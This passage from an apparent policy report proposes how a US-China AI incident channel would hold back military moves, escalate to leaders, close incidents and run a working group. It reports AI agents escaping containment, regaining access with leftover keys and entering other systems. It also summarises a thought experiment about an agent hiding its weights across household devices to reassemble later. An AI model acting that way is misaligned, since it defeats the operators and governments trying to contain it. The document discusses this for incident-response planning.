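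The exercise cannot show whether a back channel would work. Nobody played China, so no one refused a call, doubted an American explanation or demanded something in return. The organisers had scripted the second turn, so a reckless decision in the first had no consequences. They also told the players who was responsible, whereas real officials would have to establish this while the attacks continued. Players may also be calmer or bolder in a two-hour discussion than in a real crisis. Smith and colleagues present the results as an initial view and planned more runs, perhaps with players able to attribute the attack quickly. A channel's designers would learn much more from a version with Chinese and American teams in separate rooms, connected only by the proposed notice form.

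The other planning work is mostly expert judgement. At The Future Society's closed session in London in December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents. Participants said that many organisations have not tested their response plans and that uncertainty about who is in charge wastes critical time. Both points are plausible, and the record of the July incident supports the second, but the published summary does not present them as the view of every participant. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a separate RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

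### Military steps that can wait

Unlike the players' no-regret steps, some military steps would leave officials with serious regrets if the incident turned out to be an accident. The two governments could agree not to take these steps for the first 24 hours after a notice, while specialists check the facts. The following list is a proposal, and neither government has publicly made such a commitment.

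| Military step | First 24 hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on the suspected source | Hold back | It could destroy evidence or interrupt the developer's own shutdown |
| Moving ships, aircraft or missile units towards the other country | Hold back | The other side will see it and may respond in kind |
| Raising the alert level of nuclear forces | Hold back, unless independent evidence points to an attack | It shortens the time in which both sides can correct a mistake |
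| Jamming satellites or communications | Hold back | It may cut the lines that the two sides need |
| Disconnecting and checking one's own military networks | Go ahead | It protects the forces and threatens nobody |
| Routine patrols and air defence | Continue as normal | A sudden change in either direction would need explaining |

The hold would lapse after 24 hours unless leaders renewed it, and it would not limit self-defence against an armed attack. In spring 2026, a chatbot's mistake nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship, which shows why even a short delay is useful.

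Commanders will object that a hold rewards an attacker who calls its attack an accident. That risk is real, which is why the hold should be short and should not restrict defensive measures. Compliance is also harder to verify for some activities than for others. Satellites can show whether a fleet has left port, but neither side can see whether the other has started preparing a cyberattack.

The RAND players also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the confusion. Deterrent moves, such as sending bombers to the region, could easily look like preparation for war. If a government must move forces to deter a third country, it should tell the other side which forces it is moving, where they are going and when they will return.

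### When leaders must take over

Officials would have trouble using a severity scale to decide when to call the leaders, because the existing scales do not match. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* runs to Level 5, at which corrective measures fail and harm is widespread. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, have four levels, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025). An official who said "Level 4" over the channel could easily be misunderstood.

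The Institute's scale also largely measures how widespread and harmful the AI's behaviour is. An isolated incident would rank near the bottom, even in a nuclear command network. Leaders need to know about such an incident at once, so the desks should decide when to alert them based on which systems the agents have reached.

Suppose the agent in the example had entered a computer that relays warnings of missile launches to Chinese commanders. Specialists could not handle this alone, because the agent might have altered the warnings, deliberately or by accident, and Chinese commanders might suspect that Washington was trying to blind them before an attack. The Chinese desk would also probably be forbidden to confirm that the computer existed.

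The American president should then call the Chinese leader without waiting for a full technical account. The president could briefly say that an American company's agent may have entered a sensitive system, that nobody ordered it to, that American nuclear forces remain at their normal alert level, and that specialists have the information needed to stop it. Beijing would not have to say which system was involved. Chinese commanders should not act on a warning from that system until engineers have checked it, unless a separate sensor shows the same thing.

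Meanwhile, the desks would keep exchanging addresses and times. If the leaders' call went unanswered, the American side could send the same four points in writing through the hotline, the military link and the embassy.

### Cases the channel handles badly

The response to the power-company incident goes well partly because every machine has an owner someone can phone. If a copy is running on unknown machines, the desks can only circulate ways to recognise it and ask internet and cloud companies to search. The search is narrower for a large model, which needs expensive hardware found mostly in data centres, but a small model can run on a laptop.

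*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a capable agent might split its model's weights among many household devices. It would leave behind a small program that monitored the news and reassembled the agent when governments relaxed their controls. This is a thought experiment, and an agent would need considerable planning and hacking skill to carry it out. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

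The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Websites can remove the download, but that prevents only some new copies. If nobody knows who is running the agents, no government has a clear duty to send the notice. In these cases, each side should stop the agents in its own territory and share what it finds, without either accepting responsibility for the incident.

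The channel would be least reliable during an existing military crisis, such as a blockade of Taiwan. Both governments would already strongly suspect an attack, so even a notice they could check would persuade them less. Commanders would also be reluctant to hold anything back, because they could lose a real advantage by waiting a day. To reduce the risk of an accident at such a time, each government could arrange for its laboratories to stop their riskiest tests, especially tests of hacking ability, as soon as a military crisis began. The other side could not verify this, but the measure would be a small burden and would help even if only one country took it.

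Some incidents may also move too fast for consultation. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall suddenly, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when conditions become unsafe. If an AI system is actively resisting control, he recommends that officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

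The distinction is useful, but responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. Installing small automatic cut-offs for both kinds is safer. For instance, the power company's maintenance network could disconnect itself when an account began copying hundreds of files. A false alarm would then cause a few hours of manual work. Gruetzemacher himself considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure across a whole country, because a false alarm would do so much damage. A large cut-off could also look like an attack from abroad, so it should automatically notify the other country's desk.

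*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. In principle, one country could use them alone and at short notice, which is itself dangerous. The usual way to produce such a pulse is to explode a nuclear weapon far above the ground. Other nuclear powers would have minutes to decide whether a war had started, and the pulse might have disabled the equipment they needed to ask what was happening. Leaders should discuss these options well before any incident, if only to agree that nobody will use them without warning.

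### Deciding that the incident is over

The July incident shows how easily a company can declare success too early. On July 8, according to OpenAI's timeline, staff finished rebuilding the service that the agents had misused, cancelled the agents' credentials and tightened access. But agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board the same day, and three days later they entered Hugging Face. On July 19, agents from a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

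Two governments under pressure would have even more reason to announce too early that everything was under control. They can reduce the temptation by separating the end of the emergency from the closing of the incident. The emergency ends when engineers have stopped every known copy, checked any dangerous equipment and seen no unexplained activity for 24 hours. Any remaining military hold then lapses, and the leaders can leave the remaining work to the desks.

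The incident stays open until all of these conditions hold:

- Records from at least two independent parties, such as the developer and a hosting company, show that each known copy has stopped.
- The owners have replaced every password and key that the agents used, created or could have read.
- The owners have closed the routes the agents used and rebuilt the affected machines.
- Both sides have searched for leftover programs and stored keys, using the same list.
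- Whoever holds the copied files has deleted them, apart from a sealed copy kept as evidence.
- Neither side has seen related activity for 14 days.
- Each side has ended its announced countermeasures or said which ones it will keep, and until when.

The 14-day watch is a compromise. A one-week watch would have caught the overlooked version of OpenAI's model, which the company shut down six days after reporting that the work had stopped. No practical period would catch everything, given how long OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach.

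Neither government should be able to close an incident alone. The government whose company ran the agents would like to close it quickly, and the victim's government might keep it open to maintain pressure. Tying the military hold to the emergency limits what either government gains by closing the incident early or keeping it open. If they still disagree after the 14 days, each can state in writing which condition it thinks is unmet.

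Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts responders back where they started, and suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" first. In the example, engineers disabled the last copy's program at 11:10 UTC on March 9. The emergency could end at 11:10 UTC on March 10, and the incident could close on March 23 at the earliest. Until then, the power company could reconnect its maintenance network one server at a time, with outside connections limited to known contractors.

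## Running the technical working group between incidents

The duty desks deal with incidents as they happen, but somebody else has to agree on the definitions they use, fix the notice form when it fails and check that the telephone numbers still work. A working group of officials and specialists could do this, meeting on fixed dates whether or not there had been an incident.

### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

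Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID) with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and each country's own AI rules;
3. establishing procedures for incident notices;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

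Representatives appointed by the two governments would lead a coordinating group with several subgroups. The subgroups would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity staff, and would cover civilian and military matters. The governments would introduce the structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

The model for the working group is the 1998 military maritime agreement, whose 2026 meetings show roughly how much work is involved. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in Hawaii in late May and in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. In Shanghai they reviewed how both sides had applied the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose the topics for 2027. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in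 2027* reports that the American delegation included people from the Pentagon, the Pacific Fleet, the Air Force and the Coast Guard.

An AI group could copy both habits by sending people who handle incidents and ending each meeting by setting the date and topics for the next. Two meetings a year are probably too few for a subject that changes with every new model, so the subgroups would also need a monthly call.

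Karson and Koh want both governments to recognise the channel formally and to provide for its renewal. But a renewal date would let either side allow the arrangement to lapse or ask for something in return for renewing it. It would be safer for the arrangement to renew automatically unless one government gives six months' notice that it is withdrawing.

### How much should the group try to settle?

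American specialists disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts share methods without negotiating. Each side would explain how it tests models for hacking ability, for help with weapons of mass destruction and for errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that neither government acts only because the other has promised to. If neither side gives anything up, there is little to verify or bargain over. They cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, arguing that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

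That statement was harder to get than this suggests. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says it took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Beijing is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. The two states also can't set up an incident channel entirely in parallel, because their desks need the same form, threshold and deadline, which have to be negotiated. MacCarthy and Schonander do allow for a commitment to make contact between meetings when something urgent happens, so agreeing on how to do that would be a small exception to their rule.

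Paul Triolo would go further and create a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. A government that knows what its rival will not tolerate is less likely to do it by mistake. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much for the next phase and that red lines could come later, once there is some trust. A more serious objection is that a red line pressures leaders to react when somebody crosses it, and the victim of an intrusion seldom knows at first who did. A president who had declared that any AI intrusion into the power grid crossed a red line would find it harder to accept that one was an accident. But the governments could build the crisis mechanism without the red lines.

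Chris McGuire has argued that the talks should also aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Such limits might prevent an incident, whereas a notice only reports one. Beijing would probably see them as a way to keep it in second place, particularly since McGuire also wants tighter chip controls to preserve the American lead. Limits are also hard to verify because, as Sullivan points out, inspectors can count missiles but can't easily discern everything an algorithm can do. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said in October that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and the necessary data do not exist, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). McGuire has since described a more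 modest benefit, telling a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, VOA reported.

The Center for American Progress wants a working group to discuss slowing frontier development, because competition leaves too little time for research on controlling AI. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support international efforts of this kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Bessent gave the main objection on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center replies that his reasoning might change if China took part. Even then, each government would want proof that the other's laboratories had slowed, and they have no agreed way to get it.

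These proposals conflict less if one group doesn't have to handle them all. The incident group should negotiate the few things its desks must share and exchange practices on the rest. Red lines, limits and slowing down belong in separate talks, so that reporting an accident doesn't become an argument for restrictions. But if those talks never happen, the group could become good at reporting accidents while neither government does much to make them rarer.

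### Chips, concessions and dangerous knowledge

McGuire disagrees with MacCarthy and Schonander about limits on AI, but all three want export controls kept out of the safety talks. An older Brookings paper, *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, warned that talks without common objectives could become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances", and chips are the most obvious grievance to raise. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected to Washington's chip rules of November 16.

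The current arrangements make it difficult to keep the technical talks separate from trade. Both governments have confirmed November 27 for the next session of the AI dialogue, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, but they are preparing it within their trade consultations. Beijing could fairly complain that leaving chips out suits Washington, which would get its safety talks and keep its chip restrictions. The best answer is that trade negotiators, unlike the engineers in a working group, can change chip rules.

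Export controls will still affect what American delegates can say in the group. In June the US government used them to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which might otherwise send a specialist, is on the Entity List, a US list of organisations subject to export restrictions. American lawyers should settle what delegates may tell specialists from listed organisations before they meet.

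Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Topics for track IIs* that American policymakers sometimes complain about having to make concessions to China just to hold a dialogue. Karson and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to see roughly the same danger. Fixing the dates a year ahead would also help, since neither side could then demand concessions for accepting each invitation. Washington could create the same problem by making the talks conditional on limits to China's open models, which MacCarthy and Schonander advise against.

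The talks could also spread dangerous knowledge. Guest and Williams were concerned that a delegate to unofficial dialogues might help a rival build more capable systems, or reveal how capable the delegate's own country already is. Officials might do the same. Some people disclose such things deliberately to build trust, and others by accident when discussing which research their laboratories are funding.

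Safety research can carry risks too. Training a model on human feedback makes it easier to steer, but also more useful for whatever its owner wants, including military work. This complicates the Center for American Progress's proposal that both countries publish their latest research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and control. The Center argues that better techniques give no long-term competitive advantage. That may be true of some methods, but somebody would have to examine each one.

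Guest and Williams consider several topics relatively safe, including lessons from regulation, ways to detect abnormal behaviour and tests of whether a model could evade oversight. At the October event, Sheehan suggested discussing how to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that can contain a model. That would be valuable after the summer's escapes, but a full description of a sandbox could show a rival how to break into it. Delegates could begin with published designs and with failures that engineers have already fixed.

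The group doesn't need access to either side's models, because incident specialists can do most of their work from logs. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety properly without model access, and Asia Society notes that Washington can easily take this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, so a leak from a review could damage the channel more than a missed meeting would.

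### Who should attend

| Participants | What they add | Main problem | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical officials | Can read logs and test the form | Can't commit their governments | Core members, including the heads of both desks |
| Companies | Hold the records and can stop the models | May look for rivals' secrets or fear punishment | Join drills and reviews of their own incidents |
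| Military officers | Know what would alarm a commander | Beijing has often cancelled military meetings in protest | One liaison officer on each side |
| Political leads | Can approve texts and budgets | May turn a technical session into a negotiation | Open and close the annual meeting |
| Independent experts | Often know each other already | Have no authority | Prepare cases and referee drills |

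The role of companies in the group is the hardest to decide. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* gives their absence as one reason to doubt that the alert system will work. But it also reports that on September 8 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless. If OpenAI and Moonshot both attended the first meeting, they might well spend it on that dispute. It would be better to invite a company when the group needs its records.

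The two countries' technical bodies don't match either. The American testing centre, CAISI, is a government agency. Its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of institutions that doesn't test models itself, although several members do. Washington should therefore ask for named testers from those members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as the official who runs the Chinese desk. Asia Society is also watching for the involvement of Zeng Yi, a widely respected safety researcher who heads an institute in Beijing, as a sign of how China will approach the talks.

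Before the September talks, there were rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Triolo thought that would help only if both sides also brought people with expertise in AI and cybersecurity. Cai would be better as the working group's sponsor than as a regular member. He has influence over the body that supervises China's internet regulator, so he could give a duty officer there written authority to send notices.

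The US and Chinese militaries already have a working group on crisis communication, which met for the fourth time on November 2 and 3 in Washington. Its officers could start by discussing Bessent's claim, reported by AsiaOne, that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The liaison officers would tell the group when an AI incident reached a military network.

### What unofficial talks have contributed

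Diplomats call meetings between private experts "track II" talks. The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University have held such talks on AI security since 2019. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, their talks helped prepare for the 2024 Geneva meeting, and Brookings published a report in 2026 on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors. Prominent Chinese scientists, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed statements on AI red lines with Western colleagues. The number of such dialogues has grown, according to *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

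*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a visit by three American researchers to Shanghai and Beijing in late April 2026, about two weeks before the presidents' summit. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent and former White House official, presented a method adapted from intelligence work for spotting early signs of a loss of control. Mark Beall, formerly of the Pentagon, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren, who also co-wrote the AIRID proposal, explained how layers of monitoring, research into models' internal workings and AI assistants could help people supervise complex systems.

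They spoke at two forums, one at Fudan University and one in Beijing, and talked privately with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives. They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. Their account is encouraging, but they went to make the case for talks, and it doesn't record any commitment from the Chinese side. The main result of the trip was probably a set of acquaintances, which are of some use because Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

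Unofficial talks can't replace official ones. Sullivan values them but says there is "no substitute" for contact between governments, and Kyle Chan of Brookings stresses that Chinese participants need approval from the top leadership. Private experts are most useful for trying things out, because if they rehearse a drill and it goes badly, neither government is embarrassed.

### A first-year agenda

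The following timetable starts with what would help immediately if an incident happened the next day.

| Month | Task | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange contact lists and the public keys for checking signatures | Each desk has reached the other by its main and backup routes |
| From 2 | Send weekly test messages at unannounced times | The desks share a log of answer times |
| 2–4 | Agree on definitions in English and Chinese | Both sides have classified the same 20 past cases |
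| 4–5 | Try out the notice form | Each side has filled it in from public records and corrected the other's version |
| 6 | Review one public incident | The group has published a list of changes |
| 9 | Hold a joint drill | Both teams have sent, checked and closed a notice |
| 12 | Hold the annual meeting | The group has published its results and fixed the next year's dates |

**Definitions.** Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the dialogue around the three risk categories in the International AI Safety Report (misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks). The first two suit an incident group, but systemic risks are too broad for one. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, covers loss of control and grades risks, so it could supply Chinese terms. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal incident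 reports to a government. Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like regulation.

The group can measure whether its definitions work. Suppose each side independently decides which of the 20 cases require a notice. One says yes to ten and the other to 11, and they give the same answer in 15 cases. That is 75 per cent, but they would agree on about half by chance. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, gives:

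(0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

This is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The five disputed cases then become the agenda for the next call.

Chan recommends "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents that are already public. The Center for American Progress wanted the Americans to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and take questions. That incident would also suit the group's first review, because the published record is detailed and no Chinese organisation is accused. Beijing should supply the second case, so that the reviews don't become a regular inspection of American failures.

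The reviewers would replay the incident as though Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. They would ask when a notice would have been due, which entries on the form would have been wrong, and what would have happened if Beijing had sent Washington a list of suspicious addresses on July 16. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the intrusion until July 20. If the reviewers concluded that the list would have prompted OpenAI to search its logs, they would have a good argument for giving victims a way to start the exchange.

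The drill uses an invented scenario in which AI agents from a Chinese software company enter the booking system of an American port. The Chinese team gets the company's transcripts, and the American team gets the port's logs. Each team works from its own capital and may contact the other only through the desks. The organisers add three complications: the transcripts give the wrong number of agents, a news site reports a Chinese cyberattack, and the head of the American desk is on a flight. Referees record when each message goes out, who finds the error in the transcripts, and when someone first wants to call a minister.

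Beijing sends the first notice in this version because its duty officers may find it harder to act without clearance. The teams then swap roles. RAND's exercise had no Chinese players, so even a single afternoon's exercise with them would produce new evidence. People who know they are in a drill will be calmer than in a real emergency, which is one reason for the unannounced test messages. The organisers should use invented logs and flaws that have already been fixed, so that nobody learns how to break into a port.

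### Australia and other states

Karson and Koh would begin with only the United States and China because those countries lead in frontier AI, and because a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing agendas. Other countries could join later. But Australia would have no seat at first, even though an American company's agent has already entered one of its government portals.

Separate lines between every pair of countries would quickly become unmanageable, since five countries would need ten lines and 20 would need 190. A common form for notices would avoid most of the work, because every country could read the others' notices. At a United Nations meeting, Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", including shared terminology and compatible incident reporting systems, before a UN dialogue in 2027. The United States and China could contribute by publishing their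 definitions and form, without admitting other countries to the working group.

Full membership would be harder to arrange. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks might eventually grow into a network of specialist regulators, but the network of AI safety institutes launched in 2024 left China out. China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and the G7 countries have discussed an American-led coalition. If the United States brought allies into the group, China would want to add as many partners of its own, and the group would split into two blocs before it had set up basic lines of contact.

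Inviting countries for particular jobs would be easier. Singapore or another data-centre host could join a drill that involves freezing a rented machine. Australia could present the Medicare breach, which its own documents describe better than any outsider could. The two powers should review an incident in a third country only with that country's consent, and should offer it a seat in the review.

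### How an outsider could judge the group

The group could publish an annual page of numbers without revealing the content of any notice. The targets below are suggestions.

| Measure | Target after one year | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a test message | 95 per cent within 15 minutes, including nights and holidays | An officer may answer promptly but have no power to do more |
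| Time from the desk learning of an incident to its notice | Under 24 hours | Leaves out the developer's delay |
| Share of notices later confirmed | About 80 per cent | A desk can score 100 per cent by waiting until it is certain |
| Share of known qualifying incidents that had a notice | Rising each year | Leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered |
| Faults from one drill repaired before the next | At least three-quarters | An easy drill reveals few faults |
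| Meetings held on the agreed date | All | Delegates can meet and achieve nothing |

Readers should look at the confirmed notices and the missed incidents together. Suppose the desks send ten notices and later confirm nine, a confirmation rate of 90 per cent. If journalists and researchers then find 15 other incidents that met the test, the desks warned of only nine out of 24, or 38 per cent. Where officers are asked to send preliminary notices when they are unsure, a confirmation rate close to 100 per cent would be a bad sign, because it might mean they are waiting until they are sure.

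Test messages need to be frequent to give a useful estimate of how often a desk fails to answer on time. If a desk answers all 12 monthly tests on time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. With 52 successful weekly tests, the limit falls to about 6 per cent. The calculation assumes that each test is independent, and a political decision to stop answering would break that assumption. The annual figures should therefore show the weeks after a serious quarrel separately, because a run of unanswered tests then would matter more than the average for the year.

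Even if the governments publish nothing, outsiders can check whether each has named an office, whether the November 27 session took place, and whether the participants set a date for the next one.
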